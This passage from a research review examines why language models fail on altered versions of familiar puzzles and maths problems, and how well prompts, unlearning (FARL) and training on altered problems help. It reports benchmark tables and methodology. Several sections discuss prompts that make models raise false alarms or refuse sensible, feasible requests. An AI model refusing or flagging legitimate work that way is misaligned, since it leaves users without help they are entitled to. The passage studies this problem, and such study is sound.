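| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | 2.8 | 2.5% |

The overall drops in accuracy of 1 to 5 points summarise Tighidet and colleagues' results better than the 15.7 per cent drop they stress, which is the largest for any one model and type of question. That drop was for the small OLMo 3 7B Instruct, on questions that need an inference other than arithmetic or dates, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 6.5 to 24.8 points. The smaller overall drops can still matter for a strong model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate, for example, nearly doubled, from 4.3 to 7.7 per cent.

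When the models made these errors, they rarely gave the real fact, so a stored answer was usually not the direct cause. Familiar names may make a text easier to follow, or invented names may make it harder. The disadvantage is not specific to reasoning, because accuracy also fell on questions that only required finding a stated fact in the text. Counting only questions whose answers changed, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy dropped 7.8 points on these fact-finding questions and 8.0 points on reasoning questions.

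This does not contradict Malek and colleagues, who found many remnants of the original solutions in answers to trivialised puzzles. The solution to a famous puzzle is also well known, so a model may have memorised it. The MemoReason questions were new, so a model might know the facts in the article but have no stored solution.

In a further experiment, closer to altered puzzles, Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the facts in a text with invented ones. Accuracy fell until about half the facts were invented, then partly recovered as more were replaced. Texts that mix real and invented facts seem to be harder than wholly invented ones. A puzzle with one altered detail is also mostly familiar, which may be part of why it is difficult.

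### Rules for a fair test

The two versions of each problem should differ by one edit. Otherwise, a model may fail the second version for an unrelated reason, such as the harder mathematics in Huang and colleagues' edited problems. Li and colleagues checked 100 HOB rewrites, and only 4 met the standard they set for CORE-100, where the two versions differ in length by no more than two words.

People who did not write the question should agree on its answer before any model attempts it. This guards against answer keys that penalise a sensible reply, such as the one that assumed an unsuspecting thief must be standing still. The check reduces the number of questions, and Li and colleagues kept only 100 of their 141 scenarios. It also favours clear cases, so a high score doesn't show how a model handles doubtful ones.

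Researchers who add a hint need a control edit of equal length, because any extra clause might change the answer by drawing attention to an object. In CORE-100's scenario about moving a couch, the hint is that "the couch is far too heavy to carry", and the control is that it "has a light gray fabric cover". Across the scenarios, accuracy depended on the content of the clause. Irrelevant clauses changed it by at most 2 points, while stating the requirement raised it 16 points above the control for Llama 4 Scout and 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B.

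Running each question several times keeps a lucky or unlucky answer from being mistaken for a stable ability. Repeated runs matter most when researchers have chosen questions based on an earlier result, as Jo and colleagues did, because the original wording then needs a second run too. But more runs can't replace more questions. Seven answers to each of 100 scenarios still cover only 100 scenarios, which is why the intervals for CORE-100 are fairly wide despite thousands of answers.

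A human baseline shows how much of a drop in score comes from the edit making the problems harder for people too. Without the 172 participants in LingOly-TOO, the whole loss on disguised problems would have looked like a weakness of models. MemoReason has no human baseline, so it can't show whether people also find invented names harder to follow. The baseline should come from people who didn't choose the questions, or the human score will be too high, as it probably was in CORE-100.

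Once a question has gone viral, it needs replacing, because a model may get it right only by having read the answer. Matched pairs give some protection, since a memorised "drive" is wrong for one question in each pair. That protection weakens once the pairs are public, and Li and colleagues have released all of theirs. Test-makers can keep some pairs private, or generate new ones from rules as LingOly-TOO and MemoReason do, provided that people check the new versions as carefully as the old.

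## Attempts to make models notice the difference

A method for helping a model notice changes to familiar problems can improve its ability to tell altered problems from routine ones, or it can make the model more likely to treat any problem as altered, which adds false alarms. Both effects raise scores on a test that contains only altered problems, and some of the methods below have been tested only that way.

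### Stating the task before the answer

Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, became interested in the car-wash question because InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, answered "drive" when other chatbots answered "walk". Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* tests which parts of the program's instructions to its model mattered. The main part was STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result), a scheme that job candidates use to organise their answers. The model has to describe the situation, say what needs to be accomplished, choose an action and state its result.

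Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times with each set of instructions.

| Instructions | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, with STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, with STAR and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, with background notes | 20 of 20 |

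The facts about the user included the car being parked in the driveway, yet they helped much less than STAR did, and the difference is too large to be chance. Jo also attributes a gain of 10 points over STAR to the user facts and 5 points to the notes, but these gains amount to two replies and one reply.

Jo attributes the improvement to the Task step. In all 17 correct replies with STAR alone, the model described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task as getting the person there. This fits the idea that writing down the goal helps the model identify the unstated requirement. But a model that was already going to answer "drive" would probably describe the task that way too. Giving the model each version of the Task line would show whether the wording causes the answer.

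Jo did not test an errand that needs no car, such as buying a gift card at the car wash. A model using STAR might well pass, because it would have to write that the task is to buy a gift card, which gives it no reason to drive. Without this test, we can't tell whether STAR improved the model's judgement or made it favour driving.

The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR prompt, the model answered correctly in all 20 runs and in another 100 that Jo added as a check. Inside InterviewMate's full prompt of more than 60 lines, the same STAR steps produced no correct answers in 20 runs with one user profile and six correct answers in 20 runs with another.

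Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before reasoning. In a separate trial, the model began one reply with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, and ended by telling the user to drive.

That reply may not be typical. Jo's scoring program found that none of the 20 replies with one profile and seven of the 20 with the other mentioned that the car had to be there. If the model had usually reasoned well but too late, more replies should have mentioned this requirement. The full prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which left little room for reasoning. Jo did not remove these instructions one at a time, so it is unclear which of them made the replies worse.

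Jo also did not ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without STAR, so the model's perfect score does not show how much STAR contributed. The follow-up corrects the first study on another point, concluding that InterviewMate's original "drive" answer probably came from how the model played one user's profile, not from STAR.

### Prompts tested on matched pairs

Li and colleagues tested similar prompts on CORE-100, where both kinds of error are visible. They tried three prompts on four models and fixed their analysis before collecting the answers. One prompt asked the model to think step by step, which made no detectable difference. Another asked it to list the conditions necessary to achieve the goal. The third asked it to break the goal down into the steps or resources required, which is close to STAR's Task step.

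Only one of the 12 combinations gave a reliable gain. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity, its ability to choose the constrained action only when the constraint applies, from 0.84 to 0.88. With 12 comparisons, there is nearly an even chance that at least one will look significant by luck, but this gain was still significant after a correction for that.

Li and colleagues also tried a prompt outside the planned 12, asking the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable and to check whether its answer would still achieve the goal. They analysed this prompt separately because it hints at the contrast that the pairs are meant to measure. The table shows some of the results as changes in percentage points.

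| Model and prompt | Constrained action chosen, constraint applies | Constrained action chosen, constraint absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, break down the goal | +3.3 | −0.9 | +4.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, list the conditions | +2.6 | +3.6 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1, imagine a resource absent | −0.3 | +30.8 | −31.1 |
| GPT-5.4, list the conditions | +0.4 | +4.9 | −4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, break down the goal | −5.4 | +0.2 | −5.6 |
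| GPT-OSS-120B, imagine a resource absent | +0.3 | +7.3 | −7.0 |

On the pairs, prompting R1 to break down the goal reduced its missed constraints without adding false alarms, while prompting it to list the conditions reduced missed constraints but added false alarms. The two prompts would have looked about equally good if R1 had been tested on traps alone. Breaking down the goal also seems to have made GPT-OSS-120B miss more constraints, although that increase was not statistically significant after the correction.

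Asking R1 to imagine that a resource was absent raised its false-alarm rate from 12 to 43 per cent. A hypothetical case illustrates how this could happen. Someone needs ordinary photocopies and can use a cheap shop nearby or a more expensive one that also certifies documents. The cheap shop is the right choice, but a model that was asked to imagine it closed may recommend the other one to guard against that closure.

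If R1 had only become more cautious, it should also have missed fewer constraints, but its score on the traps changed by just 0.3 points. The prompt therefore made R1 worse at telling the two versions apart, which a test made only of traps would not have shown. The same prompt had no clear effect on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

Listing the conditions had seemed to work on HOB, the older and less controlled set of 500 prompts. The share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten runs rose from 66 to 75 per cent, and Llama 4 Scout's share rose from 51 to 58 per cent. But Llama's score on the main trap questions fell from 67 to 57 per cent, while its score on the versions without the constraint rose from 28 to 58 per cent. Li and colleagues therefore treat its gain on HOB as misleading. Llama did miss more constraints, but the average of the two scores rose from 48 to 58 per cent,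 so the prompt helped by the standard of paired scoring.

GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of HOB prompt, yet its selectivity on CORE-100 fell. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the pairs, the answer format or the marking caused the difference between the two results. CORE-100 is the better-controlled test, but a prompt may have less room to improve answers when the model chooses between two labelled options than when it gives open-ended advice.

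These results don't rule out a better prompt. Li and colleagues used only one wording of each prompt and did not test STAR itself. Claude Opus 4.6 already chose the constrained action every time it was needed, so it could improve only by choosing that action less often when it wasn't needed.

### Telling a model to doubt the question, or to trust it

Wu and colleagues tested three added instructions on all of SaliTrap, their set of impossible everyday tasks. The figures measure how often each model pointed out that the task was impossible and declined it.

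| Added instruction | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| Check whether the tools, materials and conditions allow the task | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Give a one-sentence verdict on feasibility, then stop or continue | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| Beware of a premise that may be impossible | 47.8% | 34.7% |

All three instructions helped a great deal, but the required verdict helped least. With it, GLM-5.1 did the whole task without objecting in only 0.2 per cent of answers, down from 27 per cent. But in more than half of its answers, the model must have either raised the problem at some point and done the task anyway, or refused without showing that it understood why. Wu and colleagues suggest that the fixed format led the model to give a perfunctory verdict that it did not use.

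This is hard to reconcile with their earlier experiment on answers in which GLM-5.1 had noticed the problem but carried on. Those answers made up 44 per cent of the benchmark, and a very similar request for a one-sentence verdict corrected 99 per cent of them. Adding the corrected answers to the tasks the model already got right would give a score of about 70 per cent, well above any in the table. Small differences in the wording or the marking apparently have large effects.

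Wu and colleagues did not test for false alarms, since every task in SaliTrap is impossible. The instruction to check the tools could help models tell possible tasks from impossible ones, because a bucket would pass the check for carrying sand and an open funnel would fail it. It could also make models refuse sensible requests. Repairing each task with one edit, such as replacing the funnel with a bucket, and testing the models again would show which happens. There is reason to expect some false alarms, because when Yang and Wang made it easier for models to reject impossible mechanics problems, three of the four models solved fewer of the valid ones.

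Jang and colleagues took the opposite approach, using hints to tell the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the problem as written. They wrote one version of the hint for each of the three bad habits they had identified. They tested Qwen3-32B on their altered competition problems and on the originals.

| | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH | Original MATH |
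|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 29.6% | 72.8% | 30.6% | 85.5% |
| Hint 1 | 42.7% | 75.7% | 40.5% | 85.5% |
| Hint 2 | 37.5% | 73.5% | 37.0% | 85.0% |
| Hint 3 | 36.0% | 69.9% | 32.0% | 87.0% |

Hint 1 raised accuracy by 13 points on the altered AIME problems and by just under 10 on the altered MATH problems, without lowering it on the originals. The margins of error are 4 to 8 points, so these gains are fairly convincing, but the gains from the other two hints are less so. Even with the best hint, the model failed more than half of the altered problems, though faulty answer keys probably account for some of those failures.

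Stopping Qwen's thinking after 2,000 tokens, as described earlier, is a bad remedy because it hurts performance on the original problems. Qwen scored 42 per cent on the altered MATH problems, slightly better than with Hint 1, but its score on the originals fell from 85.5 to 68 per cent.

This still only partly checks for false alarms. Original competition problems can show whether a hint disrupts ordinary problem-solving, but a model is unlikely to mistake them for trick questions. Plain questions worded like riddles would be a harder test.

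### Forgetting the stored answer

A prompt leaves the stored answer in the model, as does steering its activations along an internal direction. Wang and colleagues tried to remove it during training. Their method, FARL (forgetting-augmented reinforcement learning), addresses a weakness in a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each question several times. Each attempt receives credit according to how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

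credit = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two attempts reach the right answer by sound reasoning and six are wrong. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a credit of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7. If four of the six wrong attempts had instead recalled the right answer, the average would rise to 0.75, the standard deviation would stay the same, and all six correct attempts would get about 0.6. Each attempt that used sound reasoning would then get a third of its earlier credit, the same amount as each attempt that used recall.

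FARL therefore follows each round of reinforcement learning with an unlearning step, which makes the model less likely to produce the memorised answer to the training question. Wang and colleagues trained two small models distilled from DeepSeek R1 on 1,353 multiple-choice questions in mathematics and logic. They then repeated the experiment with misleading hints and planted memories that point to different wrong answers. These are the results for R1-Llama-8B.

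| Training | Followed the hint | Gave the planted answer | Accuracy, mathematics and logic | Accuracy, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 38.1% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| Correct answers without reasoning | 39.2% | 31.1% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 26.2% | 86.9% | 74.5% |
| FARL | 19.7% | 23.4% | 89.1% | 75.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. The unlearning step adds about 2 points of accuracy in mathematics and logic and 1 point elsewhere. Wang and colleagues stress larger gains of 22.8 and 5.8 per cent, but these are relative improvements over the model before any of this training, so they include the effect of the reinforcement learning.

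The experiment does not test altered problems. A model that follows fewer misleading hints may be checking its reasoning more carefully, or it may be sticking more firmly to its first answer. Sticking to the first answer helps when that answer is right, as it was for every question in this experiment. On an altered puzzle, the first answer may be the one stored for the original, and sticking to it would make the model worse. FARL also makes a model unlearn answers to particular questions, but a model can fail a variant by recalling a method, such as the remainder argument about chameleons.

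### Training on altered problems

Another approach is to include altered problems in training. Several projects from 2026 do this, but they differ in whether the alteration changes the answer.

*Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) pairs each of about 17,000 competition problems with four altered prompts and uses them to train two small Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning. A semifactual change leaves the outcome the same. The tests on new kinds of edit include competition problems with an irrelevant clause added, like the clause about Oliver's small kiwis. A gain on these would show that the model had learned to ignore a detail that doesn't matter. Noticing a change that does matter takes the opposite skill, and a model that has learned to ignore added clauses might also ignore one that changes the answer.

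*CROP* (2026) comes closer to training on matched pairs. For each problem, a language model writes a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and a version that changes one important condition, and a separate check removes faulty rewrites. The method uses the contrast to select which tokens to train on while a small model learns from a stronger one. The paraphrase helps distinguish a model that follows the meaning, which would react only to the changed condition, from one that reacts to any change in wording. The altered problem does not need a known answer, so this differs from rewarding a model for solving both problems in a pair.

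*ReverseMath* (2026) reverses problems by hiding one of the numbers, supplying the original answer, and asking for the hidden number. In Oliver's problem, for example, the model could be told that he has 190 kiwis and have to work out how many he picked on Saturday. A model can't solve the reversed problem by reciting the old answer, and the hidden number provides a reliable answer key for reinforcement learning. But the reversed problem ends with a plainly different question, so a model could learn to solve such problems and still overlook a single changed word.

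Models can also score better on altered problems because they have become better at mathematics in general. In *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations*, Yeo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) convert word problems into variables and constraints, modify those, and use a program to calculate the new answers. They adjust the difficulty to suit the model being trained, and report that both this adjustment and the symbolic changes improve small models' ability to solve mathematics problems. Such general improvement does not necessarily reduce the gap between familiar problems and their variants.

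*Seirênes* (2026) includes the most relevant test of whether training carries over. It trains a model against distracting text that changes during training. The evaluation includes Huang and colleagues' altered competition problems, among them the harder set on which the usual method fails. These edits are quite unlike the training distractions. However, the evaluation reports accuracy on the altered problems rather than the drop in accuracy from the originals, so a higher score could again reflect better mathematical skill. A fall in the share of errors that reuse the old method would be clearer evidence that the model had become better at noticing the change.

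Training can also teach a model new reactions to a question's style or formatting. In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), adding typesetting code to mathematics questions without changing their meaning made the open model Tülu3 use the algebra program SymPy 50 per cent more often, and its accuracy fell. The effect persisted in the final model, after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Training on altered problems could do similar harm if they share a recognisable style, because a model might learn to look for a catch in any question written in that style and raise false alarms on routine ones.
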